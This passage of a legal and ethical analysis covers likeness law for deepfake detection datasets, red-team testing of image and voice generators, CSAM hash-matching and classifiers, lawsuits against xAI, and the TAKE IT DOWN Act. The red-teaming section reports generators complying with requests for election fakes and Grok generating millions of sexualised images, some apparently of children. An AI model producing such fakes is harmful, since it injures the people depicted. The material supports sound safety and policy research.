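This helps people whose voices a company clones and sells, but it doesn't establish that training a detector on a voice is a use of it. The copyright claims didn't settle that question either. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains that Oetken dismissed the claim over training because the actors hadn't given enough facts about how it happened, but he allowed them to try again. He also dismissed the claim over the clones' speech, because copyright protects a particular recording and the clones were making new ones.

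The contract claims may matter more to people who build datasets. Oetken found that the actors had plausibly alleged a binding agreement, even though the two sides made it in chat messages and Lovo's staff used screen names. New York normally requires a written record of a promise that lasts indefinitely, and he held that the messages could be that record. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP*, calls the case a reminder of the hazards of "not contracting properly with people you don't employ".

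A builder who promises speakers "research only" when recruiting them could therefore have to keep that promise even after a company buys the dataset. To enforce it, the speakers wouldn't need to be famous or prove that training is a use of their likeness. This doesn't help people whose videos the builder scraped, because the builder promised them nothing.

On 20 August 2025, a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000 to a professional voice actor whose voice he had cloned for commercial videos (case 2 O 202/24). PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the court treated the clone like an imitation by a human impersonator, so the YouTuber was liable even though he had used software. Because he had published the videos, the ruling doesn't settle how the law treats a clone that stays in a laboratory.

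### Replica laws compared

Newer laws regulate replicas directly, which partly avoids the argument about training. They mostly restrict publishing a replica or supplying a tool that makes one, rather than private copying or training.

| Law | What it restricts | Who is liable | Main exceptions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, in force since July 2024 | Unauthorised advertising, publication of a voice or likeness, and tools for imitating a particular person | Advertisers, publishers and suppliers of tools | News, scholarship, satire, fleeting use | Court orders and damages |
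| California | Commercial use of a living person's identity; replicas of dead personalities in films and recordings | Commercial users; makers and distributors of the replicas | News and, for replicas of the dead, scholarship and satire | At least $750 for the living and $10,000 for the dead |
| New York | Use of a living person's identity in advertising or trade; replicas of dead performers | Whoever makes the use | News and some expressive works | Court orders and damages |
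| Illinois, amended from January 2025 | Public commercial use of an identity; knowingly distributing unauthorised replicas | Commercial users, distributors and some who knowingly help them | Broadly similar to Tennessee's | Actual loss and profits, or $1,000 if greater |
| NO FAKES, a federal bill | Publishing unauthorised replicas, and products designed mainly to make them of particular people | Publishers, suppliers of tools and some platforms | News, documentaries, scholarship, satire | At least $5,000 per work from an individual |
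| Denmark, 2025 draft | Publishing realistic imitations of anyone | Whoever publishes them | Satire, unless it is dangerous misinformation; some news reporting | Removal and compensation |

### Tennessee and liability for tools

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024*, known as the ELVIS Act, gives every individual a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. It defines a voice as an identifiable sound, whether the person's actual voice or a simulation.

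One part of the ELVIS Act applies to anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that the person didn't authorise it. Read literally, this covers a laboratory that posts a Nashville singer's genuine interviews, or fakes it made from them, for download. The Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide to state laws, notes that liability no longer depends on a commercial context and seems to be limited only by the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

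The exception for scholarship should help a university that publishes a dataset with a paper. But it applies only to the extent that the First Amendment protects the use, so calling the use research may not be enough. A company that sold the same clips to other companies would find it harder to rely on the exception.

Another exception covers showing a person as themselves in an audiovisual work, unless the work is meant to give, and does give, the false impression that it is authentic. A derived sample has to look authentic to be useful, so it may fall outside the exception. The builder can reply that it labels the clip as fake and deceives nobody who uses the dataset properly.

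The ELVIS Act also makes people liable for supplying a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a particular, identifiable person's photograph, voice or likeness, if the supplier knows that the person didn't authorise making it available. An ordinary detector isn't such a tool, because it produces a score rather than a likeness.

The software used to build a dataset carries more legal risk. FaceForensics++ published trained face-swapping models in which each decoder produces one particular person's face. If that person were in Tennessee, she could argue that producing her face is the model's main function. The researchers could reply that its main purpose is research on detection, but Tennessee's law refers to purpose "or function", so a good purpose may not be enough. A general program that can clone any voice probably carries less legal risk under this rule, although people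 can do far more damage with it.

A person who wins a suit under Tennessee's ELVIS Act can get damages and a court order to stop the use, according to Manatt's *Tennessee’s ELVIS Act Expands Publicity Rights for Individuals’ Voices*. The act also lets a record company sue if it has an exclusive contract with the musician. A laboratory that clones a well-known singer's voice might therefore face a claim from a record company before the singer makes one.

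### California, New York and Illinois

California's and New York's rules on digital replicas mostly cover people who have died. In California, a company needs permission from the heirs or other rights holders to put a replica of a dead actor in a film or recording. A dataset of separate face swaps doesn't look much like a film or recording, though a court could interpret those terms more broadly.

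Living people in California rely mainly on the older publicity law. It covers advertising and the use of a voice or likeness "on or in products", so a vendor would have to argue that training clips aren't in the detector it sells. The law covers a person's actual voice, and judges have separately protected well-known singers from deliberate imitations in advertisements.

Illinois has the broadest replica rule of the three. Its amended act bans knowingly making a recording available to the general public if it contains an unauthorised digital replica. A replica counts only if a reasonable person would take it for the individual, and good fakes in a detection dataset could easily qualify. A builder can reduce the risk by giving the fakes only to researchers it has checked, as the BabelFake team does. Posting them on an open website is much harder to defend unless an exception applies.

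All three states also restrict contract clauses that let a digital replica do work the person would otherwise have done. Such a clause can be unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses reasonably specifically and the person had no lawyer or union to negotiate it.

These contract rules probably don't affect most fakes made for detection, because nobody would have hired the participants to record hundreds of slightly altered clips. They would matter if a company recorded people for a detector under a form that allowed "any AI purpose", then sold clones of their voices for narration. The form might not give the company the permission it expected.

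### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES Act would give people across the United States a right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. It was still a bill in March 2026, when YouTube repeated its support, according to PPC Land.

The version introduced in April 2025 would cover replicas made available to the public, as well as products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people. A company that trained privately on scraped interviews and sold only the finished detector would face little risk of liability under it. A laboratory that released cloned celebrity voices would have to rely on the exception for scholarship.

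The bill would also require platforms to remove replicas after receiving a valid notice. This could help someone whose replica leaked from a dataset onto a video site, but it wouldn't remove their recording from the training data.

### Denmark's proposed ban on imitations

The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* (2025) would forbid making a realistic digital imitation of someone's physical characteristics available to the public without their consent. The protection would cover everyone, famous or not, including foreigners. It would apply even when the imitation has no commercial purpose, and would last until 50 years after the person's death. A separate rule would protect artists from imitations of their performances.

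The draft doesn't forbid making a fake and keeping it. It also applies only to imitations that people could confuse with reality, so it usually won't cover a clip that is clearly labeled as computer-generated.

This rule is hard to apply to detection datasets. Builders can't print "fake" across the training clips, because the detector would learn to look for the word, so they normally put the labels in a separate file. A researcher who downloads the whole dataset can tell which clips are fake, but someone who sees a single clip on social media can't. The draft doesn't specify whether a label in a separate file is clear enough. Its exceptions to the general ban cover satire and some news reporting, but not scientific research.

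Someone who publishes an imitation can be liable even if they meant no harm, and may have to pay compensation. The general ban carries no criminal penalty. The government's main aim is to make such imitations clearly illegal, so that people can use existing EU rules to get platforms to remove them.

The proposal has taken longer than planned. The draft that the ministry sent to the European Commission would have taken effect on 1 July 2026. The Commission issued an opinion on it in February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Culture closes consultation on bill amending Copyright Act*. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year. It still needed parliament's approval then, according to The News International's *Denmark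 moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). The bill keeps the exception for satire and its limit for dangerous misinformation, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

Stampe told B.T. that someone had turned one of her selfies into a video in which she appeared to speak. She found it a serious intrusion even if the video carried a satire label. Her reaction is close to Kirkpatrick's view that a fake can wrong someone even when it deceives nobody, but the draft mostly protects people from fakes that could deceive.

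A parliamentary question recorded in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025) cites the law professor Bernt Hugenholtz, who supports the idea behind Denmark's proposal but thinks copyright law is the wrong framework for it. According to the question, copyright traditionally helps people share and license creative work, whereas the proposal is meant to stop sharing. The draft does let people transfer the right to use an imitation by agreement. An actor could benefit from this, but someone short of money might sell the right cheaply and regret it later.

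### Famous actors and unknown people

Most of these laws protect living people whether or not they are famous. In practice, the chance of a successful claim depends a great deal on who is in the clip and what the builder does with it. This is roughly how claims by living people compare under the American laws, if nobody gave consent:

| Person and builder | Private training only | Fakes released to the public |
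|---|---|---|
| Famous actor, company selling a detector | Uncertain, because the purpose is commercial but training may not be a use | Strong, especially if the fakes appear in advertising |
| Famous actor, university | Weak | Possible in Tennessee or Illinois, unless an exception such as scholarship applies |
| Unknown person, company selling a detector | Weak, and hard to discover | Possible if people can recognise them, but often worth little |
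| Unknown person, university | Very weak | Usually weak if the release counts as scholarship |

An actor's name and face have a market price, so a court can estimate what a company should have paid to use them. The going rate for an unknown person in a deepfake dataset is closer to the $7 that DeepSpeak's participants received, and few lawyers would take a case over that amount.

Minimum awards help a little. In Illinois, a person who isn't famous and wins their case could ask for $1,000 without proving a loss. California's minimum is $750. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a company had put a man's name on 14,060 certificates without his permission, and a California appeals court allowed him one award of $750. By the same reasoning, someone who appears in hundreds of fakes in a dataset might get a single minimum payment for all of them.

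Fame also helps people bring claims under federal trademark law, which can stop companies from falsely implying that someone endorses a product. In the Lovo case, Oetken quoted an earlier ruling that a "completely anonymous face" can't support such a claim, because consumers wouldn't think an unknown person was endorsing anything. He accepted that voice actors could be known well enough to bring a claim without being celebrities, but he still dismissed the trademark claims.

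People who are not well known are also less likely to find out that their likeness or voice has been used. Lehrman and Sage learned about the clones of their voices when they heard a podcast, and friends and colleagues also recognised Lehrman's voice. If Lovo had only used their recordings to train a detector, there would have been no clones for anyone to hear.

A builder who wants to avoid publicity claims therefore has a reason to leave out celebrities and scrape ordinary people's data instead. That could make the detector worse at protecting public figures, and it would shift the burden onto people less able to object.

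## Training and testing with harmful fakes and abuse images

Builders of detection datasets often keep their fakes bland, as the BabelFake team did, so that a leak would do little damage. Some safety work can't rely on bland material. Testing whether an image generator will undress a real woman means trying it on a real person's picture, and a filter for child abuse images needs examples to learn from. This work can create or preserve material that would badly hurt a real person.

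### Choosing whom to imitate

In red-teaming, the tester chooses whom the fake depicts. It could be a colleague who agrees, an invented person, or a public figure who wasn't asked for consent.

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined voice-cloning products from six companies in a March 2025 study, summarised in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) explains that the testers used existing audio of a Consumer Reports employee. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo (the company that Lehrman and Sage sued) required customers only to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript required a recorded consent statement, and Resemble AI also had somewhat better safeguards, but neither company's safeguards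 were foolproof.

The employee presumably agreed, though people can find it hard to refuse a request from work. The study got its main result without cloning anyone outside the organisation. A cloning service can't tell from a recording whether the speaker is the customer's colleague or a stranger, so one that clones a colleague without checking would also clone a stranger. Consumer Reports named the companies and urged them to use technical means to confirm speakers' consent. It also recommended watermarking cloned audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

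A colleague can't stand in for the real person when testing a filter that depends on who the person is. In *Fake Image Factories* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested whether four image generators would make misleading pictures about that year's American presidential election. Some requests named Joe Biden or Donald Trump, neither of whom had agreed to it. The generators complied in 41% of 160 tests, but ChatGPT Plus and Microsoft's Image Creator refused every request for a picture of a candidate. The group could discover those refusals only by using the candidates' names. It also printed some of the fakes in its report, which made the problem vivid but put more fakes of the two men into circulation.

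| Subject | What a test can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting staff | Whether a tool checks for consent before it clones a voice or alters an uploaded photograph | Whether it protects famous people, or can imitate someone from a name alone |
| Invented people | Whether a tool will make a certain kind of harmful picture at all | Whether it can produce a recognisable fake of a real person |
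| Public figures | Whether filters on names work, and how convincing the fakes are | Whether it protects people it has no list of |

Testers can often avoid combining a real name with a harmful scene. They can check separately whether the generator can draw a real politician in an ordinary scene and whether it will draw an invented person in a compromising one. A generator that does both would probably also draw the politician in the compromising scene, though a filter might react only to that combination. A tester who has to try the combination can record whether the generator refused and delete any picture without publishing it. The company that runs the generator can do better by checking whether its filter stops the request before any picture is made.

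Testers need many requests to find a rare failure, but those requests produce few fakes. If a generator wrongly complies once in 1,000 requests, 40 requests give a tester about a 4% chance of seeing a failure, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. Those 3,000 requests would produce around three fakes. A generator that complied half the time would produce about 1,500, so the tester should stop once the first few dozen requests have shown a serious weakness.

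Researchers can also count fakes that users have already made. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* cites an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. By the centre's count, Grok made more than three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, and at least 23,000 appeared to show children. Counting existing images creates no new fakes, but it happens too late to protect the people already depicted.

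### Sexual fakes of adults

Sexual deepfakes are a main reason for building detectors, but researchers can sometimes build a detector without them. Tariq, Lee and Woo (2021), in *One Detector to Rule Them All*, cite an estimate that 96% of deepfakes are pornographic, and they undertook the work partly because such videos are used to harass women. They tested their detector on 200 deepfakes they found online, showing 50 celebrities and other public figures. They describe these videos as non-pornographic.

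Their detector looks at five consecutive frames at a time to catch small jumps in brightness or in the size of facial features. When they trained it on a single faking method, it did about as well as guessing on the internet videos, with an F1 score of 51%. After further training on ten videos from each of four other collections of fakes, it scored 94%. All the training material came from existing research datasets, so they used the celebrities' deepfakes only for testing.

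The team's software read frames directly from the websites without storing the celebrities' videos, and the team used only the cropped faces. It promised not to distribute any of the material. As in the same group's study of face-recognition services, it excluded minors and consulted a law professor, and the university's ethics board again required no approval. Tariq and colleagues accept that some of the celebrities may feel offended, but they printed a few stills in the paper, arguing that news media had done the same.

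Withholding the videos prevents other teams from repeating the test on the same material. The researchers kept no copies, so they couldn't repeat it either once the websites removed the videos.

Cropping works for face swaps because the traces of the swap are mostly in the face, so a detector doesn't need the body. This is also why bland face swaps can make adequate training data. "Nudify" tools leave the face alone and invent a naked body, so a detector for those fakes needs images that show bodies. Its builder could pay adult performers who agree both to pose and to have their pictures altered. On Benn's argument, using a nudify tool on strangers' Flickr photos instead would wrong each of those people, even if nobody ever opened the files.

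In England and Wales, it is an offence to create or request a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent. A tester there who tries a nudify tool on a photograph of an unwilling person may therefore commit a crime if the test succeeds. The US Take It Down Act instead punishes publishing such images. Using a photograph of a consenting adult avoids this problem, but only if that person is really free to refuse, so an employer probably shouldn't ask its own staff.

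### Finding known abuse images with PhotoDNA

Websites can find copies of known child abuse images without keeping the images themselves. They compare hashes, often using PhotoDNA, the Microsoft program at issue in *Martell v. X Corp*.

An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, but small edits change PhotoDNA's hash only slightly. The program shrinks a picture, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes within each square. Large and small copies of a picture get nearly the same numbers, and the program treats them as a match if the numbers are close enough.

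Somebody has to look at each image once, confirm that it shows abuse and add its hash to a list. A website can then hash every upload, compare the hash with the list and block a match before anyone sees it. In *Will Biometric Privacy Laws Undermine the Fight Against CSAM?*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls PhotoDNA, which works this way, a cornerstone of the fight against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but he points out that it misses edited copies whose hashes are different and images that nobody has identified before.

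British police have a database of millions of known child abuse files, and border officers can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), the scan misses images that are not yet in the database. An offender could therefore carry abuse images he took last week across the border undetected.

To find new images, a company needs a classifier, a program trained to estimate from a picture whether it shows abuse. AI generators have made this need more urgent because they can keep producing images that aren't on any list. British regulators now expect platforms to look for both known and new images. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) announced on 16 November that pornography sites would have to use hash matching. The Internet Watch Foundation, a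 British charity that finds abuse images and gets them removed, welcomed an additional duty on services to take steps against unknown material.

A classifier uses victims' images more heavily than a hash list does. Once an image's hash is on the list, matching no longer requires the image, but a developer trains a classifier by running many images through it repeatedly, and usually keeps them to test later versions. Developers can avoid using victims' images by combining a nudity detector trained on images of consenting adults with an age estimator trained on ordinary photographs. This combination may miss abuse images that contain no nudity, and it can mistake young-looking adults for children.

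### Who may hold the images

Very few organisations can safely hold abuse images. In the UK, the police and the Internet Watch Foundation work with them. Anyone else who possesses them can argue that they had a "legitimate reason", but may have to prove it in court. American platforms that find abuse images must report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a national clearing house, and preserve the reported material for a year. Since 2024, they have been allowed to keep it longer to reduce the spread of abuse material. American law has no general exception for researchers.

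A university that wants to build a classifier therefore shouldn't collect the images itself. It can send its software to an organisation that lawfully holds them. That organisation can train the classifier on its own computers and return only the finished program.

Researchers who scrape pictures can also collect abuse images by accident. NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 scraped pictures used to train nudity detectors, was available to download from June 2019, and more than 250 academic works used or cited it. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that a charity, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, examined the collection and discovered over 120 pictures of children already known or identified as victims. The charity's own account, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, says the discovery raises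 ethical concerns for AI researchers and investors.

Looking through a sample would probably not have revealed the problem. With 120 of these images among 700,000, a researcher who checked 1,000 random pictures would have had about a 16% chance of seeing even one. Checking every picture against hash lists would have been much more effective, as long as the lists included these images.

In 2023, Stanford researchers searched LAION-5B, a huge index of web pictures used to train image generators, for child sexual abuse images. Tech Newsday's *Scraped images of sexually abused children found in AI training database* explains that they didn't view any abuse content. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could. The researchers recommended checking future datasets from the start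 against hash lists, which contain digital fingerprints of known abuse images. According to US Senator Cornyn, who is sponsoring a bill on the subject, many AI companies still don't screen their data because the datasets are so large and screening takes so much computing power.

### What survivors and their organisations have said

For many survivors, the existence of the images adds to the trauma of the abuse, according to Cybertip.ca, the Canadian centre's reporting service. Of the 150 survivors who answered the centre's international survey, nearly 70% worried that someone would recognise them because of the recordings.

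Organisations that work with victims strongly support hash matching. Hannah Swirsky of the Internet Watch Foundation said that knowing more platforms could finally stop the sharing of their abuse was "a lifeline" for victims. But when the Stanford researchers found more than 3,200 suspected abuse images in LAION, some showing Canadian victims, Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian centre called it "another slap in the face to victims", according to CKPG Today's *‘Slap in the face’* (2023).

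These reactions are consistent, because hash matching stops an image from spreading, whereas everyone who downloads a dataset like NudeNet makes another copy of the images. Training a classifier in a secure facility is harder to categorize because it uses the images again but doesn't spread them.

Most of the public statements come from organisations, and nobody appears to have surveyed survivors about classifiers. Survivors may well disagree. One woman might be glad that pictures of her could help find another child, while another might want nobody to open the files again for any reason.

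Asking the victims in abuse images for consent is difficult but sometimes possible. Police have never identified many of the children, and some of those they have identified are still too young to decide. But the FBI already notifies some identified victims when investigators find their images. A classifier builder working with the authorities could use the same channel to ask victims who are now adults, although each request would remind them of the abuse again.

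### Authorised testing in the UK

Testing whether an image generator will produce child abuse images poses a legal problem because a successful test produces an illegal image. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that most companies have therefore relied on "indirect and imperfect methods". AISI describes creating or possessing the material as "illegal in all contexts", which overlooks existing defences in British law. The Home Office minister Lord Hanson (2025) writes more carefully in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies are blocked from testing or "face significant legal risk".

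Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets a minister make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The defence would apply to testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, or investigating whether someone made or adapted the technology for that purpose. Section 112 lists the offences it could cover, which include making indecent images of children, possessing extreme pornography and creating fake intimate images of adults. As of early December 2026, the government doesn't appear to have made the regulations, so testers can't yet rely on the defence.

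The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as likely testers, and AISI expects a small number of organisations to do the testing. Experts in AI and child safety are to help design rules to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and look after the researchers. The Act lets ministers attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it, charge fees and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

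Neither section sets any rule about whom a test may depict. The regulations could forbid testers to use a real child's name or photograph. Testers can use an invented child to learn whether a generator will make abuse images at all. Such a ban wouldn't protect real children completely, because a generator trained on victims' images might reproduce their features even if the tester named nobody.

Some models are made to imitate particular victims. According to the government's factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation found a webpage with links to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims. An investigator who ran one to see whether it worked would create a new abuse image of a known person. Investigators could often establish a model's purpose from its description or the files used to train it, and the regulations could require them to try this first. The Act also makes it an offence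 to make or possess such a model, with a maximum sentence of five years, but the official text shows no start date for that offence.

The defence also covers only testing. It doesn't clearly allow a company to keep the images a test produces and train a filter on them, so the company would need another legal basis for that.

The two sections don't require companies to test their generators. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. AISI warns that testing before release can't prevent all misuse, especially of models that people can download and run on their own computers. With Thorn, a child safety organisation, it has published a protocol that covers how developers and hosting sites should act on test results.

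Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that Stanford researchers have recommended a similar safe harbour in the United States. Congress would let companies test whether their generators can produce child sexual abuse material without fear of prosecution. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks states for a "good-faith CSAM prevention safe harbor". OpenAI would benefit from this, but the idea also has support outside the industry, since the Internet Watch Foundation welcomed the British version.

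### The survivors' lawsuit against xAI

In late August 2026, survivors of child sexual abuse filed a class action against xAI in a federal court in California. Their central allegation, according to CyberScoop, is that xAI used real images and videos of child abuse to train Grok's ability to make sexual deepfakes. They want damages and court orders to prevent further harm, and say the class has thousands of members.

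The lead plaintiff, Jane Doe 1, was preschool age when the abuse began. Images of her have circulated online since at least the early 2000s, and she still gets FBI notices when they turn up. According to the complaint, Grok has generated images depicting her, and known hashes of her material have appeared in deepfakes made with Grok and spread on X. The plaintiffs also argue that the company probably trained Grok on abuse images posted on X, because Grok's terms treat anything posted there as training material.

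xAI didn't respond to CyberScoop's request for comment on the suit. In January, before the survivors sued, Musk had written on X that he was "not aware of any naked underage images" made by Grok. "Literally zero," he added, and said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. His post was about Grok's output and doesn't answer the allegation about its training data. xAI has also said that it built in safeguards against sexual deepfakes, which the plaintiffs call very weak.

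The allegations are unproven, and the evidence reported so far doesn't settle whether xAI trained Grok on Jane Doe's images. A newly generated picture would normally have a new hash, so one that matched the hash of a known abuse image would probably be a close copy. But a user might have uploaded the original and asked Grok to change it. The terms of service show what xAI allowed itself to use, but don't identify the files it did use. Comparing the hashes of its training files with those of Jane Doe's images would provide much better evidence, without anyone having to look at the images.

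Another class action concerns fakes that users allegedly made with Grok and other tools. The defendants are Stability AI and xAI, now called SpaceXAI, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The allegation about training is against Stability AI. The plaintiffs claim the company released its Stable Diffusion 1.0 image model for anyone to download despite knowing it had been trained on abuse material, CyberScoop reports. One plaintiff, Jane Doe 5, says she feels "a complete lack of control" over the spread of the files made of her.

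## Carrying out a request to be removed

Someone who wants their recording out of a detection dataset may have to contact several organisations, because deleting a clip in one place doesn't delete it anywhere else. A blogger's video may be on YouTube, in a dataset, on the servers of every laboratory that downloaded the dataset, and in newer datasets built from it. Models trained on any of these copies may also retain traces of the video.

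| Where the data is | Who has to act | Deadline | What often goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original post | Whoever posted it | None | Earlier copies stay in use |
| Fake on a public platform | The platform | 48 hours for sexual images in the US, otherwise the platform's own rules | Altered copies stay up or reappear |
| Dataset | Its builder | One month to answer under EU and UK law, otherwise whatever the consent form promises | The person doesn't know about the dataset |
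| Downloaded copies | Each laboratory that has one | The same, once somebody contacts the laboratory | The builder kept no list of laboratories |
| Datasets built from it | Their builders | The same, once somebody contacts them | The clips circulate under a new name |
| Trained models | Whoever runs or hosts them | Rarely a clear one | Deleting the data leaves the model unchanged |

If the person posted the clip themselves, the original post is the simplest thing to remove. They should save a copy and the link before deleting it, since a dataset builder may need both to find the clip and to check who is asking.

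### Finding out

BabelFake's participants know they are in the dataset because they recorded themselves for it. People in scraped datasets usually have to find out for themselves, and the few tools for checking work better for photographers than for the people in their pictures.

Exposing.ai lets people check whether their images have helped train face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Datasets driving facial recognition development fueled by data privacy violations*. People search it by Flickr username or photo address, not by face. In *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created “In the Wild”* (2021), its co-founder Adam Harvey counted more than 30 datasets that use Flickr pictures. One of them, MegaFace, contains 672,057 identities from the albums of 48,383 Flickr users, or about 14 people for every account holder who could look up a username. Harvey also found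 that weddings are the most common source of photos in such datasets, so many of those people are presumably wedding guests.

NVIDIA, which made FFHQ, offers a similar search by Flickr username. To remove a photo, the account holder has to change its status on Flickr, for example by making it private or adding a tag opting out of computer-vision research. They then email NVIDIA, which checks their photos and updates the dataset. Someone who appears in another person's photo, such as a wedding guest, would have to persuade the account holder to do this.

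If a dataset includes names, people can search it by name. Microsoft's face-recognition dataset MS-Celeb-1M had ten million pictures of 100,000 people and was part of a project with a list of a million names. Harvey found journalists, artists and academics on the list, including prominent critics of surveillance. The list also included Julie Brill, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency.

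Everyone else would need a search by face. A builder who offered one would have to measure every face in the dataset, including those of people who never use the search. Each user would also have to submit a picture of their own face, and a stalker could use the search to look for someone else. YouTube's identity check guards against such abuse, but it requires people to hand over more biometric data to find out who is using their face.

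A builder could avoid measuring faces by keeping a hash of every file it downloads. Someone who still had the original picture could then check whether its hash was on the list. This wouldn't help someone who appears in a picture they have never seen.

### The 48-hour rule for sexual images

People often learn about a published fake when someone sends it to them. If the fake is sexual, American law sets a short deadline for removing it.

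U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the consent of the person in them. It covers real pictures and videos as well as "digital forgeries", fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from the real thing. The person must be identifiable, from their face or from something like a birthmark. The Act doesn't cover a face swap that isn't intimate or a cloned voice on its own, because it applies only to intimate visual material.

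The Act applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post, and to those that regularly publish intimate images without consent. It excludes email and broadband providers. A valid request must be in writing and include:

- the signature of the person depicted, or of someone they have authorised
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that they didn't consent, with any details that help to show this
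- contact details.

The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". Under FTC guidance, people don't have to report the copies themselves or have an account on the platform. Platforms should number each request and explain any refusal.

A cropped or re-encoded copy may not be "identical", so the person might have to report it separately. The FTC suggests that platforms hash the images they remove and share the hashes with other platforms through StopNCII.org, or through a service run by NCMEC if the images show minors.

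*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (Miers, 2025) accepts that these images do serious and gendered harm but calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". The Act's wording gives that worry some support, because a platform that removes an image in good faith isn't liable even if the image turns out to be lawful, while one that leaves it up risks a penalty. The Act also gives the uploader no way to appeal, so cautious platforms will probably remove some lawful pictures. Removing images quickly still has an advantage, because a platform can restore a picture it removed by mistake but can't retrieve copies of a sexual fake that people downloaded while it was deciding.

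A separate part of the Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images in certain circumstances, punishable by up to two years in prison if the images show adults. That part exempts disclosures made reasonably and in good faith for "a legitimate medical, scientific, or education purpose", but the removal rules do not. A researcher who shared sexual fakes with other laboratories through a public platform might avoid prosecution, but the platform would still have to remove the fakes if the person depicted asked.

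### Enforcement since May 2026

The removal rules took full effect on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints that day. It had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, the week before. The FTC (2026) later warned 12 companies with "nudify" tools that they appeared to have no process for requesting removal. The penalty can reach $53,088 for each violation.

In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told people to use the website if a platform hadn't removed an image or replied within 48 hours. As of early December 2026, the FTC doesn't appear to have announced a lawsuit or fine under the Act, so it is hard to judge how well the 48-hour deadline works.

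Prosecutors have moved faster in enforcing the criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) reports that in April, a man who had harassed his victims pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries. In June, federal authorities seized the domains of two websites that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of women, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*.

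The Act leaves enforcement of the removal rules to the FTC and gives the people depicted no right to sue a platform that ignores those rules. NCOSE, an American campaign group, supports a separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue those who distribute sexual fakes of them.

### Privacy complaints and where they stop

For fakes that aren't sexual, people depend mostly on each platform's own rules. Someone who finds a fake of themselves on YouTube can file a privacy complaint whether or not they have enrolled in likeness detection. YouTube considers several factors, including whether the video is parody or satire, and may refuse to remove it. Its help page on likeness detection gives no deadline for a decision.

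Genuine footage is harder to remove. Likeness detection sometimes finds real clips of an enrolled person on other people's channels, and YouTube doesn't remove these under its privacy policies. It suggests a copyright request instead, but someone a broadcaster interviewed in the street usually doesn't own the copyright, so they can't make one.

Neither a privacy complaint to YouTube nor a Take It Down notice can get files removed from a dataset held by researchers. YouTube can delete a video only from its own site, not from a university's server. The Take It Down Act covers intimate images published on public platforms. A laboratory that sends files to approved researchers isn't a public platform, and most fakes made for detection research aren't intimate images. A set of sexual fakes on a public site such as Hugging Face might be covered, because the site mainly hosts what its users upload,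 but removing the set wouldn't affect copies that researchers had already downloaded.

### How BabelFake handles a withdrawal

To get out of a dataset, the person has to deal with its builder. Segna and colleagues describe how they will handle a valid withdrawal request from a BabelFake participant:

1. They delete the participant's recordings and personal details, along with every derived sample that uses the participant's face or voice.
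2. They leave the participant out of all later versions of the dataset, which they number so that changes are traceable.
3. They notify every researcher on their register of approved recipients.
4. Those researchers must delete the participant's data from their own copies, under the data-use agreement.

The first step is to find every fake the person appears in, which the team can do only if it has recorded both the target and the donor for each clip. There are about 765 fakes per participant, so if every fake combined two people, the average participant would appear in about 1,530, half as target and half as donor. Deleting these would remove at most about 0.4% of the dataset's fakes.

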